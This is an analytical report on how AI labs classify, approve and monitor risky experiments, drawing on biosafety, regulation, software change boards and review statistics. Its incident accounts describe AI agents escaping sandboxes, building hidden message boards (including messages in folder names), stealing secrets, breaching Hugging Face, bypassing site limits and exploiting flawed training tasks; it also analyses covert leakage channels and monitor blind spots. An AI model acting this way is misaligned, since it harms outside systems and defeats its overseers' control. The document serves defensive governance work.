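Biologists often know a lot about a microbe before they work with it, and its risk group can stay the same for decades. An AI lab may have a new model every few weeks and learn what it can do only by running experiments. NIH's draft partly solves this problem for modified organisms by basing the assessment on the parent organism's risk and how the modification changes it. Similarly, a lab could give every version trained from Astra at least Astra's classification. This helps less when a new model is much stronger than all its predecessors,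 because the parent's risk is only the minimum a lab should expect from the new model.

Biosafety review also differs in scale, because a committee approves a whole project, which can last up to three years under the draft, and doesn't look at each procedure separately. Project-level review would save AI labs a lot of work too. But AI changes a lot in three years, and a project approved for one model could soon be using another with quite different abilities.

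AI labs can't treat a containment level as permanently suitable for a class of experiments, because a model, unlike the microbes in a BSL-3 laboratory, may look for weaknesses in its sandbox.

Finally, local committees can send difficult cases to NIH, which has no stake in whether a particular university gets its result. No government body does this for AI labs. A company that invents its own risk classes also decides the hardest cases itself, often while competing to release the model under review.

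### When researchers classify their own experiments

The researcher who wants to run an experiment is usually the first to classify it. Middle Tennessee State University's guide for its researchers, *Non-Exempt Experiments Summarized from the NIH Guidelines* (2026), is written for people who believe their work may belong in one of the listed categories. A researcher who wrongly believes her work falls outside them may never contact the committee.

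Under NIH's draft, the lead researcher makes a first risk assessment and the committee must make its own. Committee members can't review projects in which they are taking part or have a financial interest. This protects well against biased judgement, but only after the researcher has submitted the project.

AI labs have an advantage because their platforms can detect three of the four triggers without asking the researcher: which model she has selected, whether the classifiers are on, and what access she has requested. She still has to declare the experiment's subject, and she might describe training a model to deceive as a "robustness test", either to avoid a delay or because she thinks of it that way.

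A lab can discourage misclassification by checking a random sample of the experiments that nobody sent to review. If 20 out of 1,000 such experiments should have been reviewed and the lab checks 50, it has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 20. Sampling would probably miss any single dangerous experiment, but the lab would soon find out if misclassification were common.

Underestimating a model is harder to correct, because even an honest researcher and an accurate platform will rely on the wrong classification. OpenAI did not recognise until August that Astra might have reached a critical level, and AISI kept relying on a judgement it had made about weaker models.

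A safety margin helps. Suppose the length of hacking tasks that a lab's models can complete doubles every four months, and the lab last measured it three months ago. Its newest model may now complete tasks about

$$2^{3/4}\approx 1.7$$

times as long. If the lab wants extra controls in place before models can complete ten-hour tasks, it should introduce them when the measured length reaches about six hours. A sudden jump in ability could still exceed this margin. The first test of a new model without its safeguards therefore seems worth reviewing whatever its expected class, since a lab knows least about the model at that point.

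### What governments require

Governments mostly regulate how companies manage risk and let the companies decide which experiments need approval. This is partly because regulators have too few staff. TNW reported in August 2026 that the European Union's AI enforcement unit had roughly 36 people. That is far too few to approve thousands of experiments a week.

Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for lab staff, summarise the Californian and European rules and briefly describe New York's. Together with guidance from Australia and a voluntary agreement with the White House, the main demands are:

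| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main demands | Approval of single experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's *Securing AI testing environments* | Guidance | Controls on the testing environment | Not among its key actions |
| EU AI Act | In force, with its reach into testing disputed | Risk assessment, security and incident reports | Not for ordinary laboratory tests |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A published safety framework and incident reports | No |
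| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | A more detailed framework and faster incident reports | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, safety teams and outside auditors | Not among the reported commitments |

Australia's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, comes closest to discussing individual tests. It is mainly for leaders who authorise tests, so it assumes that someone gives permission, but its key actions are more general. Organisations should work out how an agent could misuse its tools, give the agent credentials that expire quickly, and practise shutting a test down.

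In California, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and protect model weights. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers choose much of what goes into the framework, but they can be fined up to $1 million for a violation if they don't follow it. If a company writes that a committee will review every hacking test with internet access, the state can fine it for skipping a review. The threat of fines may also give companies a reason to promise less.

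New York's law is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's usual 15 days. Neither law would have required a state official to read the plan for ExploitGym.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers testing

The European case is more complicated because companies and regulators disagree about whether the law applies to tests at all. According to a passage quoted by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the AI Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release or first use. Apollo interprets this as exempting training and experiments before any deployment, including internal deployment. On this reading, whether the Act covers an incident may depend largely on whether the company's own staff were already using the model at the time.

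The European Commission says developers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of a large pre-training run until the model is retired (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted in the same article, sees no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, designed for things put on the market, which makes it hard to apply to a model that escapes before it reaches the market.

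The Commission has nevertheless begun to enforce the Act. In October 2026, its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In its first round of requests to developers, the office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't escape.

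*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reported that by December 6 the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment despite the exemption for research. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

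Even if the Commission is right, the law would mainly require companies to assess and reduce the risks of testing, rather than to get each test approved. The Act does provide for advance approval of some tests under real-world conditions, which the research exemption doesn't cover, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains. But those are planned trials with human participants outside the laboratory, and a test that reaches strangers by accident doesn't obviously count as one.

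The code of practice that accompanies the Act leaves room for case-by-case judgement. Companies that sign it commit to defending their models against theft, including by a model that tries to copy itself out. They also commit to giving evaluators adequate access, which may include versions with minimal guardrails, as far as this is compatible with security. Someone at the company has to decide how much access is compatible with security, and that will probably differ between an offline test at its own office and a test on a contractor's machines.

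### Auditors and internal controls

The White House accord could lead to outside scrutiny of these decisions in the United States. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

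RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) includes a stricter proposal that also relies on approving plans and inspecting companies. The report examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Under its most demanding option for AI, developers would register their models, receive a risk tier and submit a security plan. The government would review and approve the plan before carrying out inspections and audits.

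An auditor could compare a sample of experiments with the company's own triggers and count how many should have gone to review but didn't. This would be a useful check on researchers who classify their own work. The company would need to have written its triggers precisely enough for an outsider to apply them, and "high-risk" and "cyber-related" are too vague without definitions.

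## How an exception is requested, approved and ended

When an experiment needs something the default forbids, the researcher has to request an exception, and someone has to decide how much to allow, for how long and with what extra protection. If a lab handles these requests carelessly, it gradually accumulates forgotten exceptions that weaken its defaults.

### What the researcher has to show

The researcher should state what the experiment has to do. "The model must be able to install Python packages" is more useful than "we need internet access", because an engineer can often provide packages without giving the model internet access. If the request is vague, the approver can only accept or reject the broadest version of it.

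The requester then has to show that the default can't meet the need, ideally by running part of the experiment under it. If the trial fails, the approver can see exactly what is missing. Without a trial, people tend to ask for whatever they had last time, and the platform team doesn't learn which features to build.

The request also needs a named owner who accepts the risk and has authority to stop the run. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym hacking evaluation and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run didn't have to stop. OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause an experiment and who can approve restarting it. An exception should name these people in advance, because an engineer who first hears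 of an experiment in the middle of the night can't easily tell whether strange behaviour is part of the test.

### What the approver grants

The approver should come from outside the project, because a team lead usually has the same deadline as the researcher, even though she may understand the experiment better than anyone.

Compensating controls have to address the risk the exception creates. A stronger virtual machine does not protect people on the internet from a model that is allowed to contact them. In July, AISI had virtual machines protecting its own systems, but open internet access also required monitoring that could block actions against outsiders, which AISI did not have.

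The approval also needs a technical limit, so that the model receives only the access the approver agreed to. At OpenAI, agents needed to download packages, but their shared credential also let them write to the package service. They used that write access to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw. After OpenAI restricted the service in early July, agents built another board by hiding messages in folder names. Permission to read should therefore exclude every kind of writing, including kinds that seem trivial.

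A permission without an expiry date can outlast the reasons for granting it. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a permission granted for a year will, by the end, cover models that can complete tasks eight times as long. It makes sense for a permission to end on a fixed date or when the researcher switches to a new model, whichever comes first. It should also expire automatically, so that nobody has to remember to withdraw it. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

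The last part is a record of what the researcher asked for, what she got, who approved it and what happened. If a lab later discovers that a model misuses some kind of access, the record shows which experiments had it. The lab can also compare the record with its network traffic. Traffic from a sandbox with no exception on file suggests a misconfiguration or an escape. This check might have revealed Anthropic's open connection if anyone had been able to see the traffic from its partner's machines.

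### Standing exemptions and emergency access

A standing exemption permits a whole class of work with no end date. AISI's open internet access for hacking tests was one. Some are reasonable. For example, the engineers who update a lab's collection of software packages need the internet every day, and making them apply each week would achieve nothing. Even a reasonable exemption needs an owner and a date when someone will check whether it still makes sense. A standing exemption that nobody chose is more worrying. A lab can create one by renewing an ordinary exception until people stop reading the request.

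Emergency access lets a person act first and explain afterwards, because waiting would do more harm. The usual example is a nurse who bypasses a login to treat a dying patient. In AI experiments, most real emergencies involve stopping something. For example, an engineer might have to get into a locked machine at three in the morning to shut down a run. A conference deadline doesn't qualify, and a planned model release probably doesn't either, because starting the experiment a few days later wouldn't hurt anyone.

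The plans OpenAI published after its incident fit this idea. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the person paged can end the experiment. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page. Nobody needs advance approval to cut off a model's access in these cases. Restoring access is a separate decision, which a lab can make slowly.

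### The Unsafe Acceptance Process

The most detailed proposal for making exceptions hard to get comes from programming. *Unsafe Impedance* (Barney and Neto, 2024) discusses Erlang and Elixir, which prevent most memory mistakes by not letting programmers handle memory addresses directly. Both languages can still load functions written in C. These share the program's memory, so a mistake in one can crash the whole program or expose data.

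Barney and Neto define unsafe impedance as the difficulty programmers face in meeting a language's requirements for unsafe code. C has none, since programmers can write unsafe code anywhere. A language that allowed no unsafe code would have infinite impedance. They consider this the ideal but admit that a version of Python with infinite impedance would be useless for machine learning, because much of Python's machine learning code is in compiled libraries written in unsafe languages.

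Their Unsafe Acceptance Process adds organisational difficulty to the technical kind. No programmer may add unsafe code alone. She has to submit a proposal to the technical and business staff responsible for the software, who start out opposed to it and require "compelling and overwhelming evidence". The proposal must prove, with measurements, that nothing except unsafe code will solve the problem. Barney and Neto list six things it should contain, and most have a fairly natural equivalent in AI experiments:

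| What the programmer submits | A possible equivalent for an AI experiment |
|---|---|
| How the lack of unsafe code is harming existing users | Which decision the lab can't make well without the result |
| The risks of unsafe code in general and of this code | The risks of internet access in general and for this model |
| The source code | The full configuration, prompts and list of permitted hosts |
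| Tests showing no unsafe behaviour in any conceivable case | Failed attempts to exceed the permission |
| The measured gain in speed | The measured difference the exception makes to the result |
| A safe alternative that helps but isn't good enough | Results from a trial under the default |

The safe alternative seems the most valuable item, because the programmer has to build it before she can argue that it falls short, and sometimes she will presumably find that it works.

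The tests are harder to apply to AI experiments. A programmer can test a small function thoroughly, but nobody can show that a new model will behave safely in every case, and the lab may be running the experiment to find out how the model behaves. The researcher can instead test the limits around the model, by checking that a sandbox allowed to reach one host can't reach any others.

The list also doesn't include an expiry date. This is understandable because unsafe code may stay in a program for years, but a lab that copied the process for its experiments would have to add one.

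Barney and Neto did not test their process on a real organisation, and they classify languages by judgement, without a scoring method. They say such a process can make unsafe code less likely but cannot rule it out. Its effect on deadlines and workarounds is unknown. Their classification is also hard to reconcile with Google's experience. They put Rust in the low-impedance group because its syntax makes unsafe code easy to write, yet Google found very few memory flaws in Android's Rust code. Rust requires programmers to mark unsafe blocks, so reviewers know where to look. Clear marking may achieve much of what Barney and Neto hope to achieve by making unsafe code harder to write, and it takes the programmer almost no effort. The equivalent for AI experiments is to make every exception visible in the experiment's configuration.

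### How much friction is useful

It is usually worth asking for effort that produces information. If a researcher spends an afternoon trying the default, both the researcher and the approver learn something, but neither learns anything from a three-week wait in a queue.

Suppose 100 researchers a year would like an exception, and 30 of them don't need one. A light process requires a short form and one trial under the default, and researchers get an answer within a day. It discourages 20 of the 30 unnecessary requests, but 2 of the 70 researchers who need an exception find it too much trouble and run their experiments elsewhere. A heavy process requires six documents and takes three weeks. It discourages 28 of the unnecessary requests, but 20 of the 70 researchers who need an exception run their experiments elsewhere.

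The heavy process prevents eight more unnecessary exceptions than the light one, but it also causes 18 more experiments to run outside the platform. The light process is better here because an unnecessary exception still comes with limits, monitoring and an owner, while an experiment on a rented machine may have none of these. The numbers are invented, and a lab would have to measure its own, but they suggest that the best amount of friction is lower than it looks to a security team that sees only submitted requests.

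People also tolerate more friction when it is harder to avoid. A researcher who could set up her own cloud machine in two hours may not wait two days for an answer. If the lab keeps the model on its own platform and blocks requests from outside, she will probably wait, because a workaround might take her two weeks. Making workarounds harder therefore lets a lab ask for more evidence, but it does not justify slow answers.

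How hard an exception is to get should also depend on who could get hurt. The scepticism that Barney and Neto recommend suits a request to put a hacking agent on the open internet, but it would be excessive when a researcher wants an ordinary container so that her offline test can use a graphics processor.

A deadline for answering requests helps as long as silence never counts as approval. If the approver hasn't replied after two days, the request should go to someone more senior.

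### Three rules on internet access

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all changed their rules on internet access in the summer and autumn of 2026, and each relies on a different test.

OpenAI first considers the type of workload. High-risk workloads get the cached service at most, while OpenAI can allow others to fetch live pages case by case. Approved connections still pass through systems that look for intrusions, data leaving the network and unusual volumes of traffic.

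The advantage is that a researcher with a high-risk workload has nobody to persuade. However, the rule depends on OpenAI recognising which workloads are high-risk. The trouble with its package service began with a spreadsheet, and if OpenAI classified similar work as ordinary today, that work could still qualify for live fetching.

Anthropic keeps cyber evaluations offline by default. If an outside evaluator needs internet access to test an unreleased model, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that go beyond their declared scope. This is a good question because people can test the answer by staging forbidden actions in a simulation and counting how many the monitor stops.

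The answer depends on the model as well as the monitor. Suppose a monitor stops 95% of the runs that go out of scope, and an evaluation has 1,000 runs. If the model goes out of scope in 1% of runs, the monitor will miss an average of one run every two evaluations. If the model goes out of scope in 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, the monitor will miss about ten in each evaluation.

A run also has to be stopped before it causes harm. Real systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package within about an hour. A monitor that checked actions only after they ran would have been too late to prevent the first installations. For its internal evaluations, Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, then ends the task and alerts a person.

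Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, October 2026). Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use. Submitting a form sends information to someone else's system, so a model with permission to browse can easily end up acting on other people's systems unless a technical control prevents it.

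In August, AISI said it would build finer network controls into its hacking tests and grant internet access only if someone actively justified it. By October 1, it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The work also covered how AISI makes decisions about risk during evaluations. Under AISI's older guidance on sandboxes, technical leads are expected to settle difficult cases with the senior people responsible for the risk.

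Justification is the weakest of the three tests on its own, because AISI had reasons for open access in July too. The rule works only if the approver also asks whether a smaller exception would be enough.

Applied to AISI's July test, the rules would probably have led to different decisions:

| Organisation | What the decision depends on | Likely result for AISI's July test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | How risky the workload is | Cached pages at most |
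| Anthropic | Whether monitoring can catch and stop out-of-scope actions | No internet, since AISI had no monitor built for the test |
| AISI, since August | Whether someone can justify the access | A way to download tools, or open access if the approver accepted the argument for realism |

OpenAI's ban protects outsiders best in hacking tests. Anthropic's question is the most useful for experiments that do get a live connection, but a lab should first restrict the connection as far as possible so that safety doesn't depend entirely on the monitor.

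### A request for a live software registry

Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants to know whether an unreleased model chooses software packages safely. Each of her 200 tasks gives the model a broken application to repair with packages from a public registry, some of which are malicious. She asks for internet access.

A platform engineer asks what the model has to do and learns that it has to find and install packages. He offers her a local copy of 5,000 common packages, stored as plain files. Unlike OpenAI's package service, the copy has no program that can fetch more.

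The researcher tries the copy. It works for 170 tasks, and another 18 work after the engineer adds missing packages. None of these 188 tasks needs an exception.

The remaining 12 tasks test whether the model detects malicious packages published in the past few days when it can choose from the whole registry. The registry is too large to copy for one test, and selecting packages in advance would do part of the work the test is meant to measure. The researcher now has a specific need and evidence that the default can't meet it. She applies to run each of the 12 tasks five times, 60 runs in all, and names the head of her research group as the owner.

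The approver is a security lead from another department. She refuses general internet access but lets the model request packages. The model writes down a package's name and version inside the sandbox. A small program outside the sandbox checks that the registry lists the package, then downloads it and passes it in. The program has no account on the registry, so it can't publish anything, and a separate firewall prevents it from contacting any other site. Each run gets its own copy of the program and can fetch at most 200 packages. A monitor watches the model and can block its actions. The permission ends on Thursday at 6 p.m., after 60 runs, or if the researcher changes the model.

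A model could still send a little information out through its choice of packages. If the registry lists 500,000 packages, each choice can carry up to

$$\log_2 500{,}000\approx 19\text{ bits},$$

so 200 choices can carry about 3,800 bits, or roughly 470 bytes. That is enough for several passwords but nowhere near enough for a model's weights, and the registry's operator is the only outsider likely to see the full sequence. The model may well know something worth leaking. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures. The security lead accepts this risk after checking that the sandbox contains no passwords.

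She is less comfortable with the downloading program, because it does much the same job as OpenAI's package service. The program is far smaller, serves one run at a time and exists for only a few days, but it may still have a flaw, so she adds the firewall.

On Monday, before the first run, a script tries to open another website, upload a package and leave a message for a later run. The first two attempts fail, as they should. The third succeeds because the program keeps downloaded files in a folder that all the runs share. The engineer gives each run a separate folder, and the experiment starts half a day late.

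On Wednesday, the model requests 40 nonexistent packages within a minute, and the monitor stops the run. The owner reads the transcript and finds that the model was guessing package names, so he lets the other runs continue.

By Thursday evening, 57 of the 60 runs have finished. The researcher asks for another day. The security lead asks what the last three runs could change, and the researcher has no good answer, so the permission ends on time. The script confirms that the sandbox can no longer download packages from the registry. The engineer adds the shared folder and the stopped run to the record, where the next person with a similar request can find them.

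### When an exception should become a default

Over the next two months, four other teams ask for the same thing. Each exception takes about 12 hours of staff time, and turning the downloading program into a platform feature would take 150 hours. Thirteen exceptions would therefore take more time than building the feature, and at this rate teams would request that many in about six and a half months. The feature would also be safer than a series of hurried copies, because the engineers could test it at length and fix it in one place.

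The platform team should build what researchers need, which may be much less than they request. Frequent requests show that a need is common, but not that granting them is safe. Even if all five teams had asked for open internet access, the right response would still be to give them a better way to get packages.

Under a simple rule, the third similar request goes to the platform team as well as the approver. The team then has to build a feature, propose a substitute that takes less work, or explain why the need should remain exceptional. Some needs should remain exceptional. For example, attacking a partner's website requires that partner's consent each time, which no feature can supply.

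The default can also become stricter. The lab can remove a permission that nobody has used for six months, and the approver should stop granting a kind of access if monitors keep stopping runs that have it.

### Signs that exceptions have become the norm

The number of new exceptions each week can hide a growing problem, because the number open at any time also depends on how long they last:

$$\text{open exceptions}=\text{new exceptions per week}\times\text{average duration in weeks}.$$

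Suppose a lab grants five new exceptions a week, each for two weeks, and a fixed share of those that reach their expiry date get another two weeks. Once the numbers settle, the renewal rate makes an enormous difference:

| Share renewed at each expiry | Average duration | Exceptions open at any time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 weeks | 10 |
| 50% | 4 weeks | 20 |
| 80% | 10 weeks | 50 |
| 90% | 20 weeks | 100 |

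The lab in the last row receives no more new requests than the lab in the first, but it has ten times as many active exceptions to its defaults. If approvers renew nearly every exception, expiry dates do little to reduce the number in force. Asking for new evidence at each renewal would help, as would sending the second renewal to a different approver.

The average age of exceptions can mislead, because many recent ones can hide a few that are very old. Someone should read the oldest ten and check whether the original owner still works at the organization, whether the experiment is still running, and which model it uses now. If an exception is older than the model it now covers, its original justification almost certainly no longer applies.

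Few exception requests may mean that the defaults suit nearly everyone, or that researchers have given up on the process. The platform's logs can help distinguish the two. If the platform blocks thousands of connections from sandboxes each week and nobody asks for access, the engineers should find out whether the models are probing the boundary or the researchers are working elsewhere.

The share of experiments that run without a given protection is a more reliable figure than the number of exception requests, because it includes experiments for which nobody requested an exception. At AISI in July, counting requests would have revealed nothing because nobody had to request internet access, even though all of its hacking tests ran without internet isolation.

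## How well human review catches dangerous experiments

Sending the right experiments to review helps little if reviewers approve the dangerous ones. No AI company seems to have published how often its reviewers notice a dangerous plan. The available evidence is indirect and comes from staff who checked training tasks at Anthropic, staff who judged suspicious runs at OpenAI, and committees that approve software changes in ordinary companies.

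### Anthropic's review of its training tasks

Anthropic's reinforcement learning tasks, known as RL environments, can reward cheating if they are flawed, for example by accepting an answer the model copied from a hidden file. By spring 2026, software was reviewing every environment before and during training, and a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged. Anthropic was producing environments faster than this system could vet them, and flaws were appearing faster than they could be filtered out or fixed.

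Suppose the software flags 100 environments a week and staff can judge 80. After ten weeks, 200 are waiting. If the lab stops adding environments, staff can clear the backlog in two and a half weeks, but it will start growing again when the lab returns to its old pace unless the lab also changes how it reviews.

During the month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic rebuilt the review process and asked the owners of environments to test and fix them. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use, and these returned to training only after repair and a new certification.

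Environments also had to meet an agreed specification. Anthropic had found that several misconfigurations caused a fraction of its runs to train on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. The new specification came with technical measures to make a repeat less likely.

The flagged environments were already in use, so the earlier checks had either missed their problems or failed to get them fixed. The flags also covered tasks that were simply broken, so the tenth of environments that were flagged were not necessarily all dangerous.

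A fixed standard probably makes review easier. Reviewers can ask whether a grader meets a written requirement instead of whether the task seems safe, and colleagues can check their answers. But the standard was introduced at the same time as the freeze and the rebuilt software, so it is hard to say how much each helped. Anthropic also admits that some flawed environments still get through.

Reviewers sometimes dismissed the software's correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long. Anthropic doesn't give a cause. Workload may have contributed, but a reviewer who has seen many false alarms might dismiss a correct flag even with plenty of time. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which extends the fixed standard to reviewers' decisions.

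These reviewers were judging tasks rather than deciding whether an experiment could start, but the flaws they looked for mattered for security. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to complete its tasks. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. All 80 environments were flawed, so the experiment overstates the effect of reviewers missing a few.

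### What OpenAI's staff decided about suspicious runs

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to look harder at what their agents were doing before the Hugging Face break-in. In late May, an internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. On June 27, after an alert about a network scan, on-call staff advised that the hacking evaluation didn't have to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

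The restart seems to have happened mainly because information was not passed on. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had identified it again in June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board or how significant the agents' communication was. They treated the incident as a compromised server and repaired it, which was reasonable given what they knew.

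The June decision is harder to explain this way, because the responders did know that agents were using the service to communicate and reach other systems. OpenAI published two accounts on August 26 that differ slightly. The technical report says the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", a line also quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), while the accompanying post says they "should have".

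All of these were judgments about live runs, so they are imperfect evidence about approval in advance. A reviewer who sees a plan before the experiment starts has more time but much less information. On June 27, staff had evidence of what the agents were doing and still let the run continue. A reviewer who had to imagine the same behaviour from a written plan would presumably have been less worried. On the other hand, a researcher who needs approval has to justify starting the experiment, while an on-call engineer may feel that she needs a good reason to interrupt a colleague's work.

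The July 7 restart is the closest of the three to approval in advance, because it let evaluations begin under new conditions. A reviewer who had read the May and June reports might well have asked whether agents could still use the rebuilt service to leave messages or reach the internet. Within two days, agents had done both. A review could have helped, but only if somebody had collected the reports.

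These decisions are public because they turned out badly. If OpenAI's staff correctly stopped 20 other runs that spring, outsiders would probably never have heard about them. The case is therefore an example of how human judgment can fail, and we can't use it to estimate how often that happens.

### Approval boards in software companies

Many companies require people outside a software team, often a change advisory board, to approve its changes before release. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) has surveyed software teams about this and other practices. By 2023 it had studied thousands of teams over nearly a decade, according to IT Revolution's *DORA* (2023).

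DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that, in its 2019 results, approval by an outside board or senior manager had a negative effect on teams' software delivery. DORA also found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, in a passage quoted by the software vendor Kosli, reported that outside approval was associated with slower releases and slower recovery from failures, and had "no correlation with change fail rate".

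Organisations with formal outside approval were also 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. This figure is less relevant to AI labs than it looks, because performance in this research includes how quickly and how often a team releases software, and waiting for approval slows a team almost by definition. The finding about failed changes matters more, because approval is meant to prevent failures.

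Even that finding is only a correlation. A bank with old, fragile systems may require outside approval and fail about as often as a newer company that doesn't, so approval could be helping the bank a lot and the comparison wouldn't show it. A company may also introduce approval because it has had failures. The surveys cover ordinary problems, such as an update that takes a website down, so they provide little evidence about whether review prevents a rare disaster.

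*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by the British regulator the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analysed financial firms' own records of more than a million technology changes made in 2019. Approval boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected nothing all year. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Major changes are more complex, so the higher rate doesn't show that the boards did harm, but it gives little sign that they were filtering out bad changes.

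Other FCA findings give more support to review. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents. Firms that used DevOps, which combines development and operations and often relies on automation, for more of their work had slightly more failed changes, though the sample was too small to be conclusive.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* helps reconcile these results. The research company's survey found that sending every change to a board, regardless of risk, was unrelated to failure rates or system availability. Effective change management was strongly correlated with availability, though this could be partly circular, since people whose systems rarely fail are likely to call their process effective. Still, the evidence against boards is mostly evidence against having them review every change.

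DORA recommends replacing outside approval with review by colleagues and automatic tests, because people far from a change may not understand its implications. This approach also makes sense for finding technical mistakes in an AI experiment. It works less well for deciding how much risk to impose on strangers, because the researcher's colleagues often want the same result she does. DORA keeps a role for boards in important decisions that trade speed against risk to the business, and whether to put a hacking agent online is such a decision.

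### Why most flags are false alarms

Review also has a statistical problem that would remain even if reviewers were quite good. Suppose 10 of a lab's 1,000 experiments are dangerous. Reviewers catch 8 of them and wrongly flag 5% of the 990 harmless ones, or about 50. The share of flagged experiments that are really dangerous is

$$\frac{8}{8+0.05\times 990}\approx 14\%.$$

About six in seven flags are false alarms, although the reviewers judged 95% of the experiments correctly. Researchers may start to see flags as a nuisance, and the people who handle them may start to expect false alarms.

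The lab could have a senior person recheck every flag. Suppose she clears 90% of the false alarms but also dismisses two of the eight real ones, as some of Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags. The remaining flags are much more reliable, but four of the ten dangerous experiments now go ahead instead of two.

Alternatively, the lab could review fewer experiments. Suppose it uses triggers, such as a request for internet access, that select 100 experiments, including nine of the ten dangerous ones. Reviewers with the same accuracy then do nearly as well with a tenth of the work:

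| Method | Experiments reviewed | Dangerous ones caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Review everything, then recheck the flags | 1,000 | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| Review only what the triggers select | 100 | 7 | 5 | 61% |

If the lighter workload let reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous experiments they saw instead of 80%, they would catch eight, as many as when they reviewed everything. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on triggers that miss very few dangerous experiments.

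In the same example, a perfect reviewer would approve 990 of the 1,000 experiments, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. The FCA's 90% could reflect good judgment. A board that rejects nothing in a year is harder to defend, unless teams fix or withdraw their bad proposals before it decides.

A lab could measure how well its own reviewers catch dangerous plans by mixing invented ones with the real requests. It would need quite a lot of invented plans to get a precise estimate. If reviewers caught 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate would run from about 44% to 97%. If they caught 80 out of 100, it would narrow to about 71% to 87%.

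### Approval in advance and monitoring during the run

A reviewer judges an experiment by what the researcher plans to do, so monitoring what the model does can catch problems that review misses. No sensible reviewer would have stopped OpenAI's spreadsheet task, but a monitor could have detected the agent trying to reach the internet through the package service. Monitoring also doesn't require a person to read every experiment, though OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

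OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring. Detectors monitor the model's internal activity, AI reviewers and investigators examine whatever seems suspicious, and people respond to the cases that remain. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. Its pause rule for the most serious alerts starts only after the alert is sent, and gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

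The main advantage of this rule is that uncertainty now leads to a pause. On June 27, the alert was real and the responders had traced it to misbehaving agents, so they could not have called it a false positive. If the rule had existed and covered that alert, they would have been expected to pause the run, but it is unclear whether a network scan would have counted as serious enough.

The rule could also have helped on July 19, when an alert went off at 12:03 p.m. UTC but responders didn't begin stopping the evaluation runs until 5:37 p.m. In between, agents read the 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud store and took over one of the underlying machines. A pause at 12:33 p.m. would have come about two hours before the first of these events.

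An hour can still be too long. On July 11, an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 4:35 a.m. Hugging Face's server disclosed confidential settings three minutes later, and by 5:04 a.m. its credentials were on the agents' message board. If a monitor had first noticed the upload and taken the full 30 minutes to alert anyone, the alert would have come after the credentials were posted.

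OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the activity much earlier and paged staff more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, especially since the monitors it had in July were not running on these evaluations. But OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognise this behaviour while investigating the incident, so the monitor may do worse on a new kind of attack. The estimate also doesn't account for false alarms. A monitor that paged staff every day would have passed the same test, and staff would soon have learned to ignore it. Finally, a page helps only if someone acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the run.

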